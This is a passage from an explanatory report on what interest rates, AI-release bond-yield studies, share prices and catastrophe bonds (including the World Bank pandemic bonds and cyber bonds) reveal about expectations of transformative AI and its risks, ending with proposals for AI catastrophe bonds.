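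Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that reciprocal scoring is worth using even if it improves only forecasts that look one to five years ahead, because a small improvement could save many lives. The method could also make forecasters work harder and explain themselves better, but it cannot detect an error that everybody shares. If all the forecasters on both teams believe the risk is 1%, they all receive a perfect score, whether the true risk is 20% or one in a million. Under the truth serum they would all score zero, whether or not they were right, and the price in a self-resolving market would never move.

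Forecasters can agree closely without having independent evidence, and language models are an example. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI researchers' question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Two teams of these models would do very well at reciprocal scoring because their answers are so similar. But Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing their training data, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

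## What interest rates reveal about expectations of advanced AI

People who lend money for 30 years must consider what it will be worth to them when they get it back. If they expect AI to make them very rich, or to kill them, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract their money. Long-term interest rates could therefore contain information about extinction as well as growth, because lenders agree to terms before anyone knows the outcome.

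Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*. Real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time. They argued that either transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, was unlikely to arrive within those decades, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

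### Why wealth and extinction both raise rates

Under the power formula described earlier, with γ at 1, the value of an extra dollar halves when consumption doubles. If people expect to consume 30% more next year, a dollar next year is worth about 77% as much to them as a dollar now. Most people are also slightly impatient. If they prefer this year to next by 1%, a borrower must promise them about $1.31 next year for a dollar today.

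The Ramsey rule gives the general relationship:

r = ρ + *g*/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and σ at 1 in the academic version of the essay, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, which makes rates least sensitive to growth, 30% growth would give a real rate of 16%.

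A risk of extinction raises interest rates in the same way as greater impatience. If *h* is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, a lender has only a 1 − *h* chance of being there to collect, so the interest rate rises by roughly *h* to compensate. A risk of 2% a year would raise the real rate from 2% to about 4%. Growth of 3% with no risk of extinction would also give 4%, so it is impossible to tell from the rate alone whether investors expect that growth or that risk.

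Uncertainty about growth pulls the other way. If consumption growth has a variance of V and follows the usual bell curve (on a logarithmic scale), the full formula is approximately

r = ρ + *h* + *g*/σ − V/(2σ²)

News about AI can therefore lower interest rates even if it raises expected growth. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of doubling people's consumption in 20 years and a 20% chance of cutting it to a quarter. Consumption rises by 65% on average. But an extra dollar is worth half as much as now in the good case and four times as much in the bad one, so on average it is worth 1.2 times as much. People then want to save more than if they expected no change, which lowers interest rates.

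For expected growth to raise interest rates, it also has to make an extra dollar less useful, and it may not. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, people soon have enough of them. If it brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, people may save heavily to afford them, even if they expect to be rich. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and add another for status. If people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, growth that enriches everyone equally leaves the value of a dollar unchanged. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise rates, so a large rise would suggest that investors expect extinction rather than rapid growth.

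### How well growth has predicted rates

To test the link between growth and interest rates, Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. They measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Many countries do not issue such bonds, so for a larger sample they took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted forecasts of inflation and an estimate of the risk that each government would default.

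When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the test, and by 0.53 points on average. At that average, 29 extra points of growth would add about 15 points to real rates. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because Chow and colleagues left out cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

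A correlation also does not show that growth expectations cause rates to move. The 2023 draft left its test of causation unfinished, but a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), concludes from cross-country data that growth expectations do move rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship, but they used short-term rates or other measures of inflation. Central banks may explain part of the difference, since they can slow growth for a year or two by raising short-term rates.

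The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner is more indirect. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, which found somewhat lower national saving where people thought nuclear war was more likely. The sample is so small that many other differences between the countries could explain that result.

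### What a real rate of 2.75% can rule out

Long-term real rates have risen since the essay appeared. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He concluded that investors were not confidently expecting 30% growth in the next few decades. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected growth of 5% rather than 2 or 3%.

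Interest rates rise surprisingly little when investors think transformative AI is possible but not certain. The table applies the model to a bond that makes one inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years. The real rate is 2% in ordinary years. In the middle column, growth has some chance of jumping to 30% after 20 years, which would lift the real rate to 31%. In the last column, humanity has the same chance of dying out before the bond pays.

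| Chance of the event | Yield if the event is explosive growth | Yield if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 10.9% | Nobody lends |

A bond's payment is worth almost nothing to investors if advanced AI has already made them extremely rich or killed everyone. A 10% chance of either outcome therefore lowers the price of a bond that pays out in 30 years by about 10%, which raises its yearly yield by only about a third of a percentage point.

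If the 30-year rate would have been 2% without AI, a rate of 2.75% would fit a chance of about 20% of either event. But nobody knows what the rate would have been. Governments have borrowed heavily, and Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains much of the rise since 2020. Companies that borrow to build data centres also push rates up, whatever households expect, and Halperin mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. The rate he quoted is therefore consistent with a chance of zero as well as a chance of 20%.

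Most forecasts of extinction would affect bond yields too little to detect. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction. Spread evenly over the years, that risk adds about 4 basis points to the interest rate, which is less than long-term yields can move in a day.

AI companies' spending suggests higher expectations of economic growth than bond yields do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model in which Wachter and Wachter infer from the companies' investment and the industry's forecasts that people expect high growth, though with great uncertainty. The companies and bond investors may disagree. A company can also rationally invest billions for a modest chance of enormous profits, and the table shows that a modest chance would barely affect bond yields.

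### Whether anyone would correct the price

Yudkowsky, who took the other side of Caplan's bet, objected that traders cannot profit from correcting interest rates before the world ends. A trader who foresees a pandemic can place a bet and collect once other investors notice the disease. If AI kills everybody suddenly, other investors will never get the chance to notice. Someone who bets on rising rates therefore wins only if those investors become convinced, well before they die, that AI is about to kill them. Yudkowsky thought that most of them never would, so low rates show only that traders do not expect a general panic.

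The profit would be large if investors did change their minds. If the yield on the bond in the table rose from 2% to 4%, its price would fall by 44%, and anyone who had sold it short would gain about that much. But a trader who correctly predicts extinction gets nothing if other investors don't panic first.

People who expect human extinction could borrow money that falls due afterwards, but few individuals can borrow enough to move the market. The biggest holders of long-term bonds have little reason to act either. Pension funds buy the bonds to cover pensions they owe in 2055, and their managers have to keep preparing for that year even if they expect humanity to be extinct by then. Hedge funds mostly care about what the bonds will be worth next year.

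Defenders of the essay argued more convincingly that AI would be more likely to speed up economic growth and cause smaller disasters first, such as wars or terrorist attacks. Interest rates would then rise while traders could still collect their winnings. The defenders conceded that Yudkowsky would be right if life went on as normal until a sudden catastrophe. On this view, bond prices should reflect the risk of a gradual disaster but might not reflect the risk of a sudden one at all.

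The objection is weaker for an economic boom that people survive, because traders can collect their profits, although the money matters less to them if everyone is rich. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth than that they do not fear extinction. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong, traders could easily make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone, but they presented their argument as only one of several models that people should consult.

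### Bond yields around AI releases

Since the level of interest rates has many causes, economists have also studied how yields change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If AI progress makes investors expect faster growth or extinction, yields should rise around these dates.

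Instead, yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell. The average fall was more than 10 basis points for some bonds and lasted through 30 trading days (about six weeks) after a model's release. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some people already knew about the model. For example, the AI testing organisation METR received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

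Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often random dates would produce equally large changes. They drew 5,000 sets of dates, each with the same number per year as the real releases. They also corrected for examining many kinds of bonds, since with enough of them one is likely to show a large change by luck. After the correction, the chance of such an extreme result if releases had no effect was 3.9% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release and 13.2% for a window of 30.

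Another test kept the release dates but shifted the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test does not assume that companies choose their release dates independently, but it had to leave out the latest releases. The corrected figures were 8% and 15%. Economists usually want 5% or less, so the evidence for an effect is fairly good over the shorter window and weak over the longer one.

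Andrews and Farboodi separated impressive releases from disappointing ones using forecasts on the website Metaculus of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 impressive releases, where the random-date test gave corrected figures of 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 disappointing releases.

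Yields also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved further forward. The correlation was 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds over the shorter window (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Over the longer window it was only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

Oddly, disappointing releases did not push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were still mildly good news about AI. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the impressive ones.

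### What the falls would mean

In a simple model like that of Chow and colleagues, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth, feel less certain about growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and abundance so great that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty explains little of the fall in yields. To account for the average release's effect on yields, investors would have to lower their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because Andrews and Farboodi set risk aversion at 2, so a one-point change in expected growth moves the interest rate by two points, while a one-point change in the chance of an extreme outcome moves it by one.

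These numbers are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Investors would have lowered their growth forecast by 1.47 percentage points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Alternatively, they would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 percentage points. Their estimate must then have been at least 2.93% when ChatGPT appeared, which would imply at least a 59% chance of such an outcome within 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi regard the model's assumptions as implausible and look for other explanations.

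They could rule out the possibility that yields fell only because investors saw a smaller chance of extinction or limitless abundance. They used their result, mentioned earlier, that the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date does not depend on the chance of extinction. For example, if an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond would otherwise sell for $40 and $60, a 10% chance of extinction before they pay reduces the prices to $36 and $54, but the ratio is still two-thirds.

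Around AI releases, ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. If yields had moved only because investors changed their estimate of the chance of extinction, the bonds' relative value would have stayed the same. The shift suggests that investors came to expect less inflation, but it does not show whether their estimate of the chance of extinction changed too.

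### Shorter windows and open models

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, warn that other economic news can distort results over periods as long as six weeks on either side of a release, even if researchers try to control for it. They used three-day windows around 26 release dates to study the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. They estimated this rate from bond prices with four models.

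The natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in those windows, or about one basis point per release. From its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, it rose by roughly one percentage point or more. The fall around releases is in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi found but much smaller, and AI releases do not explain why real rates have risen. News about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of the rise. Investors may also learn about AI from company earnings calls, rumours and everyday use, which a study of release dates would miss.

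Yields on long-term bonds still fell unusually far around impressive AI releases when Andrews and Farboodi drew their random comparison dates from meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This comparison matters because Christensen and Rudebusch found that yields also fell in the three days around those meetings, although they rose over the period as a whole.

The choice of AI models matters more. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample consists of closed models, whose developers control access to them, rather than open models, which anyone can download and modify. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 24 closed and 23 open models, including releases by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When Björkegren combined the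 two groups, the effect was close to zero.

The evidence is stronger for the difference between the groups than for the rise in yields around open releases, which could not always be distinguished from the general trend. The difference did not seem to depend on how capable the models were or whether the open ones came from China. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results change little when they add Meta and DeepSeek, so the disagreement may partly reflect which other models each study includes.

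If both studies are right, investors are reacting to more than faster AI progress, since open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may care who will profit from AI. Open models could also lead many more companies to borrow and invest, because they can adapt the models for their own use. But with fewer than 50 releases, the contrast could still come from other events around the same dates.

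### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Several economists argue that yields can fall when investors become more optimistic about AI. In a model by Maresca, AI enriches shareholders, while people who buy safe bonds miss those gains and may earn less from their work. The bond buyers save more to protect themselves, which lowers the interest rate on safe loans. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate falls almost to zero even though economic growth rises from 2% to 11%. In such an economy, low interest rates would be weak evidence of whether investors expected transformative AI.

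Andrews and Farboodi describe a related model by Caballero, in which most of the gains from AI go to wealthy households. These households save a larger share of their money than others do, and the extra savings push interest rates down. In this model, yields can fall even if nearly everyone expects to consume more, so it is a more optimistic explanation than Maresca's.

A third explanation is that AI makes government bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and could lower ordinary bond yields by about 70 basis points, even after accounting for faster growth raising real interest rates. The benefit to bondholders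 would shrink if Congress used the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

If this were the main reason, the price of insurance against a US government default should fall after good news about AI, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in those prices. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around impressive releases, which a change in the government's finances would not obviously explain. Kung, Lustig and Paron's theory also does not easily explain Björkegren's results, because open models should raise productivity and tax revenue too. Maresca's and Caballero's theories explain the contrast better if investors think open models will spread the gains more widely, but nobody has tested this directly.

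Christensen and Rudebusch mention another theory, which Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, supports. The theory is that if AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, inflation will stay low and the central bank can keep interest rates down. They found no support for any of these theories in data on saving or in forecasters' expectations of inflation.

Chow and colleagues would take a sharp rise in long-term real interest rates as a sign that investors expect transformative AI. If Maresca is right, that expectation could lower rates instead. Anyone using rates as a warning would have to know which model is correct, and the evidence from releases has not settled the question.

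### Share prices

Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it lowers their prices, while hope of an AI boom may raise them. If investors expect both, prices may hardly move. Chow and colleagues add that the companies that develop transformative AI may not be publicly traded. Even if they are, they may not keep the profits, because a government might nationalise them or they might have promised to give the profits away.

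Faster growth can even reduce share prices, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits. In the simplest model, where profits grow as fast as consumption, a share's price is its yearly profit divided by ρ + *g*/σ − *g*. If σ is 1, growth has no effect on the price. If σ is 0.5 and ρ is 1%, shares sell for 50 times profits when growth is 1% but only 25 times when growth is 3%. If σ is above 1, faster growth raises prices. Estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so economists do not know whether faster growth should raise or lower the average share price.

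Good news about AI can lower the share price of a particular AI company. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, lost $589 billion in market value. Many people blamed R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier. R1 had raised doubts about whether AI developers needed to spend so much. The fall did not mean investors had become more pessimistic about what AI could do.

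High prices for AI shares are not a clear sign of optimism either. In the model from Chen's *Hedging the Singularity*, described earlier, an AI breakthrough makes the typical household poorer, so investors may pay more for AI shares as insurance. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around AI releases, whether impressive or disappointing.

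## How catastrophe bonds work and how they have performed

It is easier to tell what investors think about a particular danger from catastrophe bonds than from interest rates or share prices, which respond to many other things. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose their principal only if a defined disaster happens, and the bonds provide money when it does. Insurers use them mainly to cover hurricanes and earthquakes that would produce more claims than they could comfortably pay.

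### How the money moves

Suppose a Florida insurer can afford $1 billion in claims from a single hurricane and wants cover for the next $200 million. The insurer, as the bond's sponsor, sets up a special-purpose company, often in Bermuda, solely for this deal. The company sells $200 million of three-year bonds to investors and puts the money in a fund that holds short-term US government debt. Each year the insurer pays the company a premium of $12 million, or 6% of the cover, which the company passes on to investors along with the fund's interest. If the fund earns 4%, investors receive a yearly interest payment, or coupon, of 10%.

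If no hurricane costs the insurer more than $1 billion in those three years, the investors get their $200 million back. If one costs $1.1 billion, the company gives the insurer $100 million, and the investors lose half their principal. If one costs $1.2 billion or more, they lose all of it, but they cannot lose more than they invested. The insurer does not have to repay the money it receives.

Since the company already holds the cash, the insurer can count on it even if the hurricane bankrupts other insurers. The collateral has to be safe, though. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, four catastrophe bonds got into trouble even though no disaster had triggered them, because Lehman had guaranteed the value of their collateral.

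### Choosing a trigger

The Florida bond has an indemnity trigger, which means the payout depends on the sponsoring insurer's actual losses. The payout therefore matches what the insurer needs, but somebody has to check the claims before the bond pays. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) puts the usual delay at months or even years. The insurer may also be less careful about doubtful claims once investors are paying for them.

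An industry-index trigger is based on an independent estimate of all insurers' combined losses. An insurer with 5% of the Florida market might choose a trigger of $20 billion, because its own share would then be about $1 billion. But if a storm hit the towns where most of its customers live, it could lose $1.2 billion while the industry lost only $15 billion, and the bond would pay nothing. The risk of such a mismatch is called basis risk. A mismatch can also favour the insurer, if industry losses reach $20 billion while its own are below $1 billion.

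A parametric trigger depends on a physical measurement, such as wind speed, or on another figure that is quickly available, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic. Madhav and colleagues say this kind of trigger can release money within days or weeks, but the basis risk is usually larger. Jamaica had a bond whose trigger depended on the path of a hurricane and the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024, but the pressure did not fall far enough, so the bond paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa, a much stronger storm, struck in October 2025, and Jamaica received the full $150 million.

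It can be hard to say whether a parametric trigger has worked. Madhav and colleagues imagine a bond that pays when 20 people in South Asia have died of the Nipah virus. In an outbreak of 40 cases, 19 people die within three weeks. The last patient dies a week later, which triggers the payout even though the outbreak is over. Investors might call this a false alarm, while the government might need the money to cover what it has already spent. A government can also raise the count by testing more people because a payout is available and so finding more cases. This is good for public health but bad for investors who had assumed less testing.

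### Expected loss and the premium on top

The spread is the yearly interest that investors receive beyond what the collateral earns. It consists of the expected loss plus a premium for taking the risk. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*, an entry in a trade website's directory of catastrophe bonds, describes a $300 million deal from December 2025 that protects the insurer Beazley against large cyber losses. It has three classes, which cover different ranges of loss from a single event:

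| Class | Size | Range of Beazley's loss | Yearly chance of any loss to investors | Expected loss | Spread | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

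Each class covers only a share of the losses in its range. If one event cost Beazley $800 million, Class C would lose all of its $60 million, Class B would lose half of its $100 million and Class A would lose nothing, so Beazley would receive $110 million. Investors in Class A receive $9.8 million a year and should expect to lose about $1.1 million a year on average.

Most catastrophe bonds pay much less relative to their expected loss. According to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, the average ratio of spread to expected loss across the whole market was 2.44 in the last quarter of 2025. The economists Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul studied about 250 bonds in 2008 and found a long-run average of about 2.7. At that ratio, a hurricane bond with an expected loss of 2% would have a spread of about 5.4%.

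That spread is nearly three times the expected loss. A Florida hurricane barely changes total consumption, so the higher value of a dollar in bad times can explain little of the gap. Other possible reasons are that few investors specialise in these bonds, the bonds can be hard to sell quickly, and the estimate of expected loss may be wrong.

That estimate comes from a commercial modelling firm. For hurricanes, the firm simulates many thousands of years of storms, estimates the damage each would do to the insured buildings and averages the losses. Investors usually start from the same figure, so if 50 funds rely on one model, the price largely reflects that model's estimate, including its errors. The sale documents can be more informative than the price, because readers can learn the modelled probabilities from them without having to guess the size of the risk premium. The table above implies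 that Beazley's modeller, RMS, put the yearly chance of an event costing Beazley over $500 million at 2.33%, and over $1 billion at 0.98%.

Spreads also change with how much money investors have available. After a costly hurricane, some investors have lost capital and others have it tied up in unsettled claims, so the rest can demand higher spreads, even if the chance of a hurricane next year is the same. The average spread on Beazley's cyber bonds fell from 12.25% for the three that covered it from 2024 to 8.83% for the classes in the table, even though the average modelled loss rose from 1.15% to 1.39%. Artemis attributes the fall to plentiful capital and investors' growing familiarity with the risk. Someone judging risk by the spread alone would have concluded that the newer bonds were much safer.

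### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, donors were slow to send money. The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to have money ready for the next outbreak. On 28 June 2017 it priced $320 million of three-year bonds and $105 million of swaps, contracts that provide similar cover. The $225 million of Class A bonds covered new strains of flu and coronaviruses, and paid 6.50 percentage points above LIBOR, then a standard short-term interest rate. The $95 million of Class B bonds covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid 11.10 points above LIBOR (World Bank 2017). Donor governments paid the premiums, and any payouts were for the world's poorest countries.

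The modelling firm AIR Worldwide put the expected loss at 3.57% a year for Class A and 7.74% for Class B, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. The coupons paid only about 1.8 and 1.4 times the expected loss, which is low for a new kind of risk. Demand was so strong that the spread on Class A fell during the sale from an initial range of 7.25 to 8% to 6.9%, although the modelled risk had not changed. These spreads are Artemis' figures, which are 0.4 points above the Bank's. Investors may have wanted a risk unrelated to hurricanes, or thought the bonds were less likely to pay out than AIR's model suggested.

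They had some reason to think so, because a payout required several conditions at once. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists at least 250 cases, at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank, and at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Confirmed cases had to make up more than 20% of the total. At least 12 weeks had to pass after the outbreak began, and cases in the eligible countries still had to be growing exponentially by AIR's calculation. Even then, Class A could lose no more than 16.67% of its principal to a coronavirus.

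The first serious test was an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. By December, enough people had died for Class B investors to lose 30% of their principal, but the bonds also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and the disease had not crossed a border. It reached Uganda in June 2019, when the death toll was almost 1,400, high enough for a 60% loss, or $57 million. But only four people died in Uganda, and the insurance never paid for this outbreak, which lasted until 2020. The facility also had a "cash window" of donors' money that a committee could release at its discretion. It provided $50 million for this outbreak and $11.4 million for a smaller one earlier in 2018.

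The bonds' prices reacted quickly to COVID-19. In late February 2020, buyers were offering around 45 to 55 cents on the dollar for Class B, and by 2 March some offered only 5 cents. If holders would realistically either be repaid in full or lose everything, those prices implied that the chance of a total loss had risen from about half to 95%. The prices were a good forecast of the payout but not an early warning of the disease, which already had 80,000 known cases. Class A prices made less sense. Some buyers offered 75 to 80 cents, although the coronavirus could cost holders at most 16.67 cents, so the discount probably reflected a shortage of buyers more than expectations about the pandemic.

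AIR's first calculation in April found that cases in the eligible countries were not growing fast enough to meet the growth condition. Artemis suggests that falling numbers in China, which was eligible, lowered the growth figure. On 17 April, five weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, AIR reported that the condition had first been met on 31 March. The payout was $195.84 million. Class B bonds and swaps lost their full $150 million, and Class A lost the other $45.84 million. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided the money among 64 countries, which got between $1 million and $15 million each. The swap money had arrived in April, and The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that the bond money was due on 15 May. The last transfers to countries took until the end of September.

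Critics thought the Bank had promised much faster payouts. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, said in 2017 that money would go out "with the first case" of Ebola, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020), but the trigger conditions could not have worked that fast. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that the Bank had made a payout less likely to attract investors. *Pandemic bonds* (Jonas, 2019) urged the Bank to invest instead in ordinary public health and veterinary systems, which by the Bank's own analyses return 25 to 88% a year.

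The Bank replied that the bonds insured against rare, severe outbreaks that crossed borders. Its adviser Mukesh Chawla told Financial Advisor in *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* that the facility was meant to fill the gap between an initial outbreak and large-scale aid. The Bank also points out that when the COVID-19 trigger was met, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. Meenan answers in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases were spread over 59 countries, so the emergency was obvious much earlier. Meenan mainly blames the growth condition, which required 12 weeks of data and could easily have blocked the payout if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

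The Bank's defence is reasonable for Ebola, since the bonds were never designed for an outbreak in one country. It is weaker for COVID-19, because the conditions delayed money for the kind of disaster the bonds covered. The poorest countries received $195.84 million, more than the $107.2 million donors paid in premiums, but this was partly luck because the pandemic began in the last year of the cover. If the swaps carried the same risks as the bonds, AIR's figures imply an average payout of only about $64 million over three years. Paying $107 million for that could make sense if the money arrived quickly. Countries could not spend any of the payout on preparing for an outbreak. The Bank let the cover lapse in July 2020.

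### Cyber bonds as a precedent for AI

Bonds that cover cyberattacks are the most useful precedent for proposed AI catastrophe bonds. With both risks, there are few past disasters to study, people may cause the harm deliberately, and a flaw in one widely used system can hurt thousands of companies at once.

Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, lists the early deals. The first public one, from the insurer AXIS in November 2023, paid 9.75 percentage points more than the fund that held its collateral, according to Insurance Journal (2023). "Public" here means that large investors can resell the bonds to each other under an American regulation, Rule 144A. Public deals up to the end of 2025 came to about $1.2 billion:

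| Date | Sponsor | Size | What triggers a payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AXIS | $75 million | Sponsor's loss from one event |
| December 2023 | Chubb | $150 million | Sponsor's loss from one event |
| December 2023 | Beazley | $140 million | Sponsor's loss from one event |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re | $50 million | Industry's loss from one event |
| May 2024 | Beazley | $160 million | Sponsor's loss from one event |
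| September 2024 | Beazley | $210 million | Sponsor's loss from one event |
| Late 2025 | Chubb | $150 million | Total losses over a year |
| December 2025 | Beazley | $300 million | Sponsor's loss from one event |

Parametric triggers are rare in this market. In April 2024, Hannover Re arranged a $13.75 million private bond that pays according to how long parts of a major American cloud provider are out of service. An outage is easy to time, but an attack that steals data from thousands of companies without shutting down the cloud would not trigger a payment.

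Pain's interviews with sponsors, investors and brokers help explain why premiums on cyber bonds averaged 6.49 times expected loss in late 2025. The risk was unfamiliar, and contracts differed in how they defined an event and in what they excluded, such as war or attacks on critical infrastructure. Investors also feared that a major cyberattack would reduce the value of their other assets, so they would lose money on the bond just when they were poorer. That is a better reason for a high premium than any that applies to hurricane bonds.

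In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected firms, which could use it to repair their systems. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (2026), the head of the insurer Arch warned that Mythos could make cyber losses faster, larger and more widespread. In *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), the modelling firm CyberCube called Mythos a good reason to review its assumptions about sudden changes. CyberCube's existing models gave a 10% chance that insurers' yearly claims would exceed their plans by 20% of premiums.

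The investment manager Man Group was less worried, arguing in July that most cyber bonds should be well protected because they cover only very large losses from single events (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). For example, if criminals with better AI carried out 40 separate attacks that cost Beazley $20 million each, Beazley would lose $800 million, but the bonds in the earlier table would pay nothing. If a single attack through one piece of popular software cost Beazley $800 million, the bonds would pay $110 million.

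Man Group's argument therefore holds for more frequent attacks but not for a single enormous one, which AI could also make more likely. It is less reassuring for investors in Chubb's newer bond, which adds up losses over a year. If attackers used one AI model to exploit 50 flaws in a month, Beazley and its investors might disagree about whether that was one event or 50. Beazley's newest bonds run to the end of 2028, but the expected losses in their sale documents date from before Mythos.

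No public cyber bonds had appeared in 2026 by 7 September (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). The rating agency S&P thought the market was small because insurers could get plenty of cover from ordinary reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers (Willard, 2026, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*), so Mythos may not explain the lack of new bonds. Beazley returned on 23 November with a new bond for at least $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). If investors demand a much higher spread than in 2025 for a similar modelled loss, Mythos may be part of the reason, but so may a change in the amount of capital available for such bonds.

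## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

Two proposals from 2026 would extend catastrophe bonds to harm that AI systems cause. In both, AI developers sponsor the bonds and pay less if they appear safer. The bonds could therefore compensate victims and, if their price followed the danger closely enough, also give developers a financial reason to reduce it.

### A coupon that depends on a safety index

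In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026), Daniel Reti proposes selling the risk of the worst AI disasters to investors in hurricane bonds, who already accept rare, very large losses. Reti argues that ordinary insurers cannot cover these disasters, such as a cyberattack by an AI that badly damages the power grid. Insurers have no record of past losses from which to set a price, and one event could cost more than any single insurer has.

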